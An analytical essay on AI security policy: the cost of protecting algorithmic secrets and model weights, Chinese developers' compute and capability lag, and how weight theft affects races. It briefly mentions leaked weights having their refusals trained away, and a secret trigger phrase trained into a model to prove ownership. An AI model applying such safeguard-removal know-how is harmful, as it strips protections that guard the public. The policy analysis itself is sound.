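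At ISL5 they can't work remotely, and the company might require them to live on or next to the site. No one works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, which is a serious handicap in AI research. Dr Chen may know of a dataset that would make one step of the recipe unnecessary, but she can't suggest it if she has never seen the recipe, and her colleagues can't suggest it if they don't know about the dataset.

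ISL5 would also restrict certain insights to people with clearance from a single country, such as the United States. Many leading AI researchers are foreign citizens, so American companies would lose some of their best staff. The Star notes that under federal and Californian law, OpenAI cannot refuse to employ people because of their nationality. Partly for such reasons, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company aiming for ISL4 or ISL5 might need government help and should start planning years ahead.

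The experts mainly disagreed about whether a particular company's insights were valuable enough to justify strict security. Few disputed that such security was necessary or that it would be expensive. Experts from the intelligence world mostly considered shielded rooms and similar measures essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that these measures were worth the money.

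### How much a threefold saving is worth

At the 2012–2023 rate of progress, with the compute needed halving about every eight months, an insight that cuts it threefold is worth about a year of average progress:

8 months × log₂(3) = 12.7 months

Ho and colleagues, who estimated that rate, give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time, so the same insight could be worth anywhere from 8 to 22 months.

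Now suppose that a leader has ten times the effective compute of a rival, counting both chips and methods. The rival steals an insight that the leader already uses, and the insight cuts the compute it needs threefold. Its effective compute triples, and the gap shrinks:

10 ÷ 3 = 3.3

The most important assumption is that the leader makes no further gains. If the leader's methods keep improving threefold a year while the rival adds nothing of its own, the gap grows from 3.3 back to ten in a year. If the leader also increases its compute fivefold a year, as frontier developers have done, the gap returns to ten in about five months. It stays at 3.3 only if the rival improves as fast as the leader.

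The example also assumes that the tenfold gap already includes the insight. If the leader has ten times as many chips and is also the only one using the insight, the gap in effective compute starts at thirtyfold and narrows to tenfold when a rival steals the insight. Stealing the leader's methods can remove a rival's disadvantage in methods but not in chips, and to make up for having fewer chips, the rival needs better methods than the leader's.

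Finally, the rival must have the staff and data to use the insight, must not have already found part of it, and must save as much from it as the leader does. The last condition may not hold, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many savings grow with the amount of compute. Ten years of progress that others had estimated at 22,000-fold might be only 20-fold for a very small training run of 10¹⁶ operations. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute is far above that scale, so it would lose much less of the saving.

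The same paper finds that progress has been very uneven. At the scale of 2023, the move to the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the measured gains in logarithmic terms, and DeepMind's 2022 finding accounts for most of the rest. An insight that brings a threefold gain is therefore rare, and someone who steals an ordinary training trick will usually gain much less than a year.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) also suggests that secret methods matter less at the frontier than behind it. The study compared the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models. Methods that spread across the industry were worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute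 over the period, while the compute behind the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold.

Behind the frontier, some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others to reach the same score. This advantage comes partly from better data and outputs from teacher models, so a thief who stole only secret methods would gain less. The study offers little evidence about reinforcement learning, because its data end two months after DeepSeek released R1. OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5, the top-scoring model at the end of the period, so the growth figure depends on an outside estimate.

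Secrecy could still matter more in future. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) presents a model in which developers with less compute catch up, partly because everyone benefits from new methods. The paper includes the caveat that catching up could become substantially slower if the leading companies keep their methods to themselves.

### Whether to protect secrets before weights

In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays, Aschenbrenner argued that developers needed to secure their algorithmic secrets years before their weights. He wrote that GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the methods behind them, and that weights would become vital only when models approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. But developers were already inventing the methods that would produce such models, he argued, and better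 security later could not take back a leaked method.

He estimated that having these secrets is equivalent to having ten to a hundred times as much compute. Like Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, he assumed that methods improve about threefold a year, so the secrets would be equivalent to a lead of two to four years. By comparison, he guessed that American export controls raised the cost of compute for Chinese developers about threefold.

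He also thought companies could keep the secrets. Thousands of employees had access to them, but he estimated that only dozens needed the key details of any one breakthrough, and a company could vet and monitor that many people. He pointed to trading firms that stay ahead even though an employee could give away their methods in an hour's conversation. If security slowed each American developer by 10 per cent, no company would want to tighten it first, but he thought the country would be better off if all of them did.

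Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, disagreed in 2025. He suspected that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would be too burdensome, because people can carry them in their heads and pass them on in a sentence or two. Compartmentalizing research also leaves fewer people to work on each problem. No company was then more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so one that slowed its research by half, or annoyed its researchers into leaving, would soon lose its lead. He thought protecting weights was more realistic, though he accepted that some secrets were worth protecting for a time.

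The two agree that weights need strong protection but disagree about how long an algorithmic secret would last and how much a company would have to slow down to keep it.

The best test so far is o1. Aschenbrenner correctly named reinforcement learning as a likely source of the next breakthroughs, and OpenAI announced o1 within months of his essays. But DeepSeek matched o1 about four months later. There is no public evidence that it stole the method, and better security would not have hidden what OpenAI had announced. This supports Brundage, at least for insights that customers can see in use. A hidden training trick might stay secret much longer, and outsiders would not know about it, so the known cases probably make secrets look shorter-lived than they are.

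Aschenbrenner also predicted that American developers would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in mid-2026. The known cases do not confirm this. Fortune (2024) reported that a group OpenAI suspected of being based in China emailed malware to OpenAI staff in 2024, but the company's filters blocked the messages. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage, but Toner says that much of what he took concerned Google's AI chips. The prediction may still have come true without the public knowing, since companies may not notice a theft, and OpenAI kept quiet about the one it found in 2023.

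Staff moving between companies has been a bigger problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. Vetting would not have stopped the OpenAI researchers who left for Meta in 2025. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend exit procedures and confidentiality agreements for people who leave, but these do little about what a researcher remembers. Aschenbrenner's list of measures includes giving staff much less freedom to leave, but California law gives companies little power to impose this.

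Brundage's hopes for protecting weights have not been met either. More than a year and a half after he wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly still at or just below SL3, well short of the security needed to stop a determined state.

A rough calculation shows that the benefit of stricter security depends heavily on how much it slows research. Suppose stricter measures keep a company's insights secret for four months longer, about as long as DeepSeek took to match o1. At the average rate of progress, those four months are equivalent to about 40 per cent more compute. If the measures slow the company's research by 10 per cent, as in Aschenbrenner's example, it loses 1.2 months a year to a competitor that has not slowed down, and the benefit lasts a little over three years. If they slow it by half, as in Brundage's, the benefit lasts eight months.

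## MiniMax and Z.ai, which have the know-how but a fraction of the compute

A rival that learned all of a leader's secret methods would still need chips to use them. MiniMax and Z.ai are good test cases for how far a developer can get with relatively few. Both can read the published research and hire experienced engineers, and American agencies accuse both of training on American models' outputs. But according to Epoch AI, Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

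Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI, and it has released language models called GLM since 2021. MiniMax, based in Shanghai, makes language models and a video generator called Hailuo, which brought in about a third of the company's revenue in 2025. Both companies listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, which required them to publish what they spent on compute for research and development. Most AI companies keep that figure private.

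### What the share listings disclosed

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those figures with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI. A final training run produces a released model. The rest of the R&D compute spending goes to experiments, generating training data, and models that the company never releases.

| | MiniMax | Z.ai | OpenAI |
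|---|---|---|---|
| Period | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 | 2024 |
| Research compute | $141 million | $216 million | About $5 billion |
| Share spent on final runs | 22.6% | 12.3% | 9.6% |
| Final runs, in dollars | $32 million | $27 million | Nearly $500 million |

The two Chinese companies disclosed only their totals. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations each model took to train:

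cost = operations ÷ (chip's top speed × fraction achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Z.ai's GLM-4.5, released in the summer of 2025, took about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. An H800, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, can do 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At a quarter of that speed, the run would have needed 4.9 million chip-hours, which would cost about $10 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu allow for speeds of 15 to 35 per cent of the maximum and prices of $1.50 to $3, which would put the cost between $5 million and $25 million. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released at about the same time, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 15 times as many as GLM-4.5.

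Z.ai's total covers rented compute but not the chips the company owns, so its real spending was somewhat higher. The rented compute alone cost about twice the company's 2025 revenue of $105 million. Investors have been willing to cover the difference. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion at its listing to $65 billion in July 2026, and the company plans a second listing in Shanghai to raise more money.

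### How close Z.ai came

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The American government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). The table compares GLM-5.2 with two stronger American models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners.

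| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 98.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| ExploitBench (attacking a web browser's code) | 21.4% | 40.7% | 57.2% |

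Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. The mathematics and science tests have probably become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. This is a simpler explanation than tuning to public tests, because GLM-5.2 was also far behind on ExploitBench, which is public.

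CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world when it came out, which would put MiniMax's open models slightly behind it. MiniMax briefly led in October 2025, when its M2 got the highest score of any open-weight model on Artificial Analysis' index.

### How far behind Chinese models are

A capability lag is the time since the frontier reached a trailing developer's current level. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

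Both Epoch AI and CAISI use item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates how able each model is and how hard each task is at the same time. In CAISI's version:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model looked only two months behind. In CAISI's method, a model has an even chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty matches its ability. CAISI reports ability on a scale where every additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task where V4 Pro has an even chance.

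The choice of test mattered as much for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which drew wide attention in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), put it about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis' index, which then gave more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. On a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index, the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. Britain's AI Security Institute had earlier estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

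A company that is improving more slowly than the leader takes longer to reach today's frontier than its current lag. scaling01 fitted a trend line to Z.ai's scores and projected that the company would match Mythos Preview at the end of December 2026, nearly nine months after Anthropic released it.

Estimates from autumn 2026 disagree on how far behind Chinese models are. By September, Mozilla had put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a gap of about 3 per cent, the smallest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure continues the decline that Bloomberg Intelligence had measured, from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).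 These percentages measure differences in performance, so they don't directly show how many months behind the Chinese models are. A small difference can also mean that models are nearing the maximum score on the tests. On Artificial Analysis' harder October index, for instance, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 got little more than half the leader's score. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and the crackdown on distillation.

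Four to eight months is a fair summary of the estimates that use broad sets of tests. The autumn figures don't justify anything more precise.

### Why a follower still runs experiments

A follower can learn from others which ideas work, so it should be able to skip many failed experiments and spend a larger share of its research compute on final runs than the leader does. If copying were effortless, that share would approach 100 per cent.

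MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, which fits the theory, as does Anthropic's report that MiniMax collected more of Claude's outputs than DeepSeek or Moonshot did. Z.ai's share does not fit, because it is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's figure is also uncertain, because one video model, Hailuo 02, may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2 per cent, which Denain and Wu treat as a lower bound because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on video research.

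Data from three companies, with such wide margins, don't support a firm conclusion. The shares also don't show the difference in scale. Excluding final runs, OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute in the year studied, while MiniMax and Z.ai together spent about $300 million in theirs. Z.ai got to within about half a year of the frontier with far less exploration than OpenAI, and it is hard to see how it could have done so without learning from others. But it still had to spend seven times as much on other research compute as on final runs, so a company that knows what worked elsewhere evidently still has a lot to find out.

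### Whether the routes close a tenfold gap

A method that saves compute helps a follower catch up only if it saves the follower more than it saves the leader. Epoch AI applies this test to each way a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute might make up the difference. In symbols:

remaining gap = original gap × leader's saving ÷ follower's saving

If both sides adopt a technique that cuts the compute they need threefold, a tenfold compute gap remains tenfold. If only the follower cuts its needs, and does so fourfold, the effective gap shrinks to 2.5-fold.

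Inventing better methods is the only approach that could take a follower past the leader. Companies short of compute have a strong incentive to save it, and they can risk an unusual design because they lose less if a run fails. But testing ideas takes compute too, and the leaders can pay more for researchers, so Epoch AI suspects that the leaders have the advantage in invention, if anyone does.

Copying the leader's methods closes less of the gap than a follower might expect, because the leader can copy the follower's methods too and keeps improving while the follower trains.

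Training on a leader's outputs passes the test best, because the follower gains capabilities the leader has already paid to develop. But a severalfold saving would only narrow a tenfold compute gap, not close it. Epoch AI concludes that companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that.

Z.ai's record fits this fairly well. If effective compute at the frontier grows about fifteenfold a year, a 15-fold disadvantage like GLM-4.5's should mean a lag of a year. GLM-5.2 lagged by about six months, which corresponds to a gap of only √15, or 3.9. Something therefore made up the remaining factor of about four. This estimate is crude because it combines a speculative figure for GPT-5 with a lag measured on a later model. It also can't separate the effects of distillation, good engineering and a narrowing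 compute gap. But it does explain how a company with a small fraction of the leader's compute can be only months behind.

### What a frontier model costs and who can pay

Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run, but the formula and assumptions used for GLM-4.5 give rough estimates of $150 million for GPT-5 and $1.1 billion for Grok 4, both released in the summer of 2025. The Grok 4 estimate relies on Epoch AI's speculative figure of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Cottier and other researchers found in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive runs had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Another year of that growth would give a range of $350 million to $2.7 billion, so $1 billion is a reasonable central guess for a frontier run in late 2026.

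That would be nearly three times what MiniMax and Z.ai together spent on research compute in the years they disclosed. A developer that can pay only for the final run can't do the research that comes before it. If final runs still take a tenth of research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, a company that spends $1 billion a year on them needs to spend about $10 billion a year on research compute, which is more than SSI has raised in total.

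Many large companies and governments could afford to spend $1 billion once. Judging by known spending and wealth, only about seven companies can both afford $10 billion a year and buy the chips freely: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI, Microsoft and Amazon. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have the money, but export controls limit what they can buy with it. Including them and the few governments rich enough to try, the total is perhaps 10 to 15 organisations.

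Money doesn't guarantee a frontier model, as Meta found with Llama 4. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts only three American companies as champions at the frontier, against a changing group of dozens in China. Most of the Chinese companies can't afford a frontier training run, but they can still sell slightly older models for much less, which may be the better business.

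### The case against treating compute as decisive

The same Epoch AI data include models that outscored rivals built with far more compute. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.3 on the capabilities index and Grok 3 scored 138.7, although xAI had used almost a hundred times as much compute. GPT-5 outscored Grok 4 with about an eighth as much. Reasoning explains much of the first result, since the version of Grok 3 in that comparison did not have it, so a new method made up for much of the difference in compute.

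The compute needed to reach a given level of ability also keeps falling. R1 took about a fifth of GPT-4's compute, less than two years later, and scored well above it. More developers can therefore reach any given level each year, though by then the frontier has moved. This trend should worry someone concerned mainly with the spread of dangerous abilities more than someone concerned with who is in front.

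Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, went further after Kimi K3 and declared that China had caught up. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes his report as saying that the model had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind. scaling01's more mundane explanation is that American companies had stronger models ready but were holding them back while the release rules were uncertain. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4, so it is not a good example of doing without scale.

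Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues the opposite, that better methods multiply compute but cannot replace it, because finding them takes experiments, which need compute. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but what Z.ai and MiniMax spent is consistent with its argument. *2028* cites a forecast that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

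Chinese developers can get around a shortage of domestic chips by smuggling foreign ones or renting them abroad. This is a reason to doubt that the compute gap will last, not that compute matters. Renting has not closed the gap so far, because the figures MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed already include rented compute, which makes up all of MiniMax's research compute and most of Z.ai's. Renting may also be getting harder. The American government moved to restrict remote access to American chips in November 2026, and the newsletter ChinaTalk predicted that the rule would slow China's AI.

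Epoch AI thought in April that the gap was unlikely to narrow much within the next two or three years, but was much less sure about later years. The gap might widen if the leaders can run more and better AI models to speed up their own research. Tang Jie of Z.ai has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may already be widening.

The present lag also depends on what Chinese companies get from the United States. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese models' abilities into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips, distillation, training tasks bought from American suppliers, and people returning from American companies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of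 China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. If so, a lag measured while those sources were available is a poor guide to what Z.ai or MiniMax could do without them. Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 may be an early test of this.

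## What stolen weights would add

Z.ai came within about half a year of the frontier with a small fraction of the leaders' compute, and there is no public evidence that it stole anyone's weights. Stealing a leader's weights would have given it a leading model at once, but would not necessarily have made it a frontier developer.

Suppose twelve organisations know how to build a frontier model. Nine have enough chips to run one at scale, and five of those nine can also afford to train one and have done so. If the best model's weights then leak to all twelve, the number running a frontier model rises from five to nine, but still only five can build the next one, because nobody has gained chips or money. When those five release better models a year later, the other four fall behind again unless they can steal the new weights.

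Meta's release of OPT-175B to researchers in 2022 had much the same effect. But the example is too simple, because having a current model can help an organisation build the next one.

### Building on a stolen model

A thief can skip pretraining and start from the stolen weights. DeepSeek turned V3-Base into R1 for a small fraction of what it cost to train V3. Someone who stole a strong model and was good at reinforcement learning could also improve it for much less than it would cost to train a new one from scratch. Anysphere lawfully started from an existing model when it built its coding model on Kimi K2.5. Theft could therefore add to the number of organisations working at the frontier until the leaders moved to a larger base model.

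The stolen model would also be an ideal teacher. Its new owner could read its full chains of thought and see the probability it gave to every possible next token, and no one could cut off its access. But distilling through an API has one advantage for a rival that is short of chips. The data comes from American companies' computers, which leaves the rival's own free for other work (CNAS, 2026), whereas a thief has to run the teacher itself. The Cipher Brief opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that Chinese developers could distil stolen models into smaller, cheaper ones to bypass export controls on chips. Distillation could reduce the number of chips they need, but they would still need some to generate the data, train the smaller models and serve them to customers.

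A model can also do research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic in October 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (2^0.8 = 1.74). At that rate, a developer does in 12 months what would otherwise take about 20.

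A thief would gain less, because it already has models of its own. If those speed up its research 1.4-fold, for example, and the stolen model would speed it up 1.7-fold, switching would make its research only about 1.2 times as fast as before (1.7 ÷ 1.4). The thief would also have fewer chips than Anthropic for running AI researchers and testing their ideas.

In the invented example, suppose two of the four newcomers can each pay for a third of a frontier training run. If the stolen model helps them find methods that cut the compute needed by two-thirds, they can afford to build the model that only the five could build before. But the five can run the same model on more chips. If they find the same saving, they will use it to train something better, and the two newcomers will be as far behind as before. Research with a stolen model therefore increases the number of frontier developers only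 if the model helps the thief more than it helps the leaders.

### Models that nobody outside can use

Stealing the weights may be the only quick way for a rival to get the capabilities of a model that its developer keeps to itself. The rival cannot distill a model it cannot query, and it cannot read about methods the developer has not published. It can still hire the developer's researchers or learn the developer's secrets, but it must then train its own model, which takes months.

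In April 2026, only selected partners could use Anthropic's Mythos. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently but were growing. He said this was because leading models had begun to give an advantage in cyberattacks, and because China had no access to Mythos and would have to steal it to find out what it could do. He added that AI companies hold lists of thousands of newly found software flaws, which make them attractive targets even to someone with no interest in the models.

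The gap between the models companies have and the ones they sell can matter a great deal. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies have restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their methods. They are moving their own systems to newer cryptography and expect to finish in the first half of 2027. A thief who took one of these models before then might be able to find the weaknesses while many systems were still exposed. But the two companies made such discoveries independently, so securing one model's weights does not keep its abilities exclusive for long.

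Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research. In his example, a lagging country could leap ahead by stealing a model that makes its developer's research five times as fast. A thief with enough chips would then do a year's research in about ten weeks. He thinks a stolen model that doesn't speed up research may be worth much less, particularly when open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Current estimates of that lag are closer to four to eight months, which makes theft somewhat more worthwhile than he supposes.

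He also notes that a model trained on the company's internal documents might repeat its secrets to anyone who asked. An intruder who can copy the weights has probably taken many of those secrets too. A real theft might therefore give a rival both a model to run and some of the knowledge needed to build the next one.

### One thief or everyone

A state that stole a model would have reasons to keep the theft secret. Banerjee notes that publishing the weights would harm its diplomatic relations, and that the developer could prove the model was its own, for example by training it beforehand to respond to a secret phrase. The developer would then improve its security, and the state might not be able to steal another model. The state would also have little reason to sell access to the public, because with few chips it could not match the developer's prices. It might sell a copy to another government,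 perhaps for more than $100 million.

So a theft by one state would probably add one or a few users, all of them governments. In the invented example, the number of users running the best model would rise from five to six. The sixth could use it for spying, weapons research or its own AI programme, and the developer might never find out.

Banerjee thinks a thief with ideological motives might publish the weights instead. The count would then rise from nine to thousands, because an organisation that needs the model only for itself can run it on a dozen or so chips. Any of them could also train away the model's refusals. Yet a public leak would change any one rival's position less than a secret theft would, since its competitors would get the same model on the same day. The public leak is therefore worse for misuse, but the secret theft is at least as bad if the concern is that a particular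 government will overtake the leader.

### Brundage's case for protecting weights

Brundage doubted that companies could keep most of their algorithmic secrets, and RAND's study of how to protect them suggests that stopping the most capable states from stealing them would be very burdensome. Brundage still thought weights were worth protecting. Algorithmic secrets are valuable only because someone can use them, on chips, to make better weights or get more out of existing ones, and governments can control chips to some extent. Most chips run models rather than train them, so it matters who has the best weights even after the methods have spread.

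Brundage also argued that the task is feasible, because so few people need direct access to the weights. He compared weights to the private keys held by the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. Such a key could be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet its owners routinely keep it safe while people all over the world rely on it. In the data centre he imagines, weights can leave only if several parties approve. Equipment at both ends of every cable lets through only certain kinds of requests and answers, up to a set volume each day, and anything else prompts a careful review.

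The comparison with keys is imperfect because a key is tiny and can stay inside one specialised device, while a popular model has to sit in the memory of thousands of chips that are constantly processing customers' requests. Brundage hoped that confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it, would help. When he wrote in 2025, by all accounts it could not yet handle models as large as the ones companies were selling.

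His aim was to make stealing a model much more expensive than recreating it. The Stuxnet attack, which the United States and Israel used to sabotage an Iranian nuclear site, reportedly cost about $1 billion. A reasonable guess is that the final training run of a frontier model in late 2026 would cost about as much. For a state that could train its own model, an attack that expensive would barely be worthwhile if it saved only the cost of the final run. But it would also save the cost of the research before that run, and months of waiting, so the state might well pay more.

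Two objections to Brundage's view are that DeepSeek matched o1 cheaply and that rivals can distil a model without access to its weights. He replied that DeepSeek's full costs were far higher than the quoted ones, and that it would eventually have to spend hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on a single training run. He also expected distillation to be insufficient in some cases, such as when an attacker needed the base model itself. The evidence since then mostly supports him. Distillation seems to cut the compute a rival needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but stealing a model would save it the whole training run.

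### What a head start is worth

The value of protecting weights also depends on what the leader does with the extra time. In an online exchange, the commenter tlevin argued that theft could force the leader to rush. Another commenter, Habryka, doubted that better security would slow the race.

In tlevin's example, X, a company or country, has an AI agent that can automate 90 per cent of AI research. At full speed, X needs four months to train a significantly better model with the agent, and four more to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A rival, Y, obtains the agent's weights. Y has a fifth of X's compute, so each step takes Y 5 × 4 = 20 months.

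On these figures X would finish in eight months and Y in 40, so X would have no need to hurry. But neither side knows the figures. X gives an 80 per cent chance that one of its own steps will take two to eight months, and the same chance that one of Y's will take five to 80. A cautious X plans for the low end, which tlevin takes to mean that Y might have superintelligence in five months. X then can't spare time or compute for safety, especially as it can't check any promise by Y to slow down.

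Without the weights, Y would need about 18 months (range 12 to 24) to build an equally good agent. X could then count on 12 + 5 = 17 months. In that time, it could do its eight months of work with a little under half its compute, use the rest to make its models safe, and have a year longer to negotiate with Y.

However, the five months is a low estimate for one step, and Y has to take two, so X has at least ten months after a theft and 22 without one. A theft still shortens X's time by 12 months, but X would usually win even if it planned cautiously. After a theft, X could lose if its own steps were slow, because two steps of eight months each would take 16 months, longer than the ten it might have.

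The 18 months may also be too long. At the fifteenfold yearly growth in effective compute described earlier, a fivefold disadvantage in compute corresponds to a lag of only about seven months (12 × log 5 ÷ log 15), provided Y's methods are as good as X's. Chinese developers have trailed by roughly four to eight. If Y could catch up in as little as four months by the open routes, the example looks like this:

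| How Y gets a model as good as X's | Time X can count on | Compute X can spare for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Steals the weights | 10 months | 20% |
| Uses the open routes, in 4 months at the quickest | 14 months | 43% |
| Builds its own, in 12 months at the quickest | 22 months | 64% |

The last column assumes that halving the compute doubles the time. Under these assumptions, securing the weights gives X four extra months if the other routes are open, and 12 if Y would take as long without the weights as tlevin supposed. Four months would still be valuable at such a moment. Twelve would be more realistic if X had never released the agent, because Y would have had none of its outputs to train on.

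### Habryka's replies

Habryka thought easy copying might remove much of the reason to race, since a developer that expects its rivals to catch up almost immediately has less to gain from being first. He also thought secrecy could make rivals more afraid of each other. Suppose two countries have equally good models, but each sees a 30 per cent chance that the other is well ahead. If being behind would be disastrous, each will spend more to be safe, notice the other doing the same, and spend more again. Seeing each other's models, even through theft, could stop this. He tentatively guessed that the best arrangement would let major nations use one another's models.

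In reply, tlevin suggested that rivals could give each other limited API access and keep the weights secure. Habryka accepted that this would give much of the same benefit if it worked, but pointed out that Y could hardly tell whether it was using X's best model or a deliberately weakened one. He thought seeing a rival's model was a greater benefit than weakening the motive to sprint.

Habryka compared this to countries counting each other's nuclear weapons, and tlevin's objection to the comparison is hard to answer. Inspecting a missile does not give the inspector a missile, and missiles do not help anyone design better missiles. A country with several thousand of them gains almost nothing by building more, so two countries can stop there. An AI that does AI research has no such obvious stopping point, and whoever fails to use it may fall far behind. Habryka agreed that spreading the best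 model would let more of the world's computers do AI research with it, and that this was a strong argument against spreading it. But he thought compute would probably matter more than weights or methods, which would make the nuclear comparison closer.

Habryka did not expect anyone to protect weights from a determined state, which he thought would be unprecedented for a system that needs internet access or that thousands of people use. Another participant replied that the important question is when strong security arrives. For commercial reasons, a company might build a model that makes AI research ten times as fast, and China might steal it before the company's security is ready. The American government might then secure the company and race to stay ahead of a rival that has the same model. If the security had come first, the United States would have had a larger lead and a stronger negotiating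 position.

Formal models of races do not settle whether seeing a rival's progress makes a race safer. In the simple model in *Racing to the precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, teams can skimp on safety to finish first, and the danger rises with the number of teams and with how much they know about each other. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found two opposite effects in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. States that discover they are far apart compete less, but rivals that discover they are close may cut corners on safety to win, as an earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, explains.

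Habryka's two countries are close, so in this model showing them where they stand could make matters worse. Theft is more troubling because it both shows the thief how good the leader's AI model is and narrows the gap between them. Habryka's argument is stronger if countries mainly fear being behind and would be content to be level.

*Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) summarises a model in which firms that trust each other very little always race to disaster, however much they can see of each other's activity. At intermediate levels of trust, quicker detection can at first make things worse, because each firm prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped.

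### Whether better security makes a race more attractive

A forum post, *Hot Take*, considers two extremes of Habryka's point about copying. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would profit from training one, and few would pay to do it. If theft were impossible, the first to reach artificial general intelligence could dominate everyone else, so companies and countries would have a strong reason to race. Better security should therefore encourage racing by making victory more valuable and defeat worse. *Hot Take* calls it puzzling that investors had just put $40 billion into OpenAI although states could almost certainly steal its models.

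Insecure weights evidently have not prevented a race, perhaps partly because theft takes away less of the profit than the argument assumes. A thief needs chips and customers, and the developer can keep selling its model, and the better one that follows, to people who would not buy from a thief. Investors may also expect to earn enough in the months before anyone catches up.

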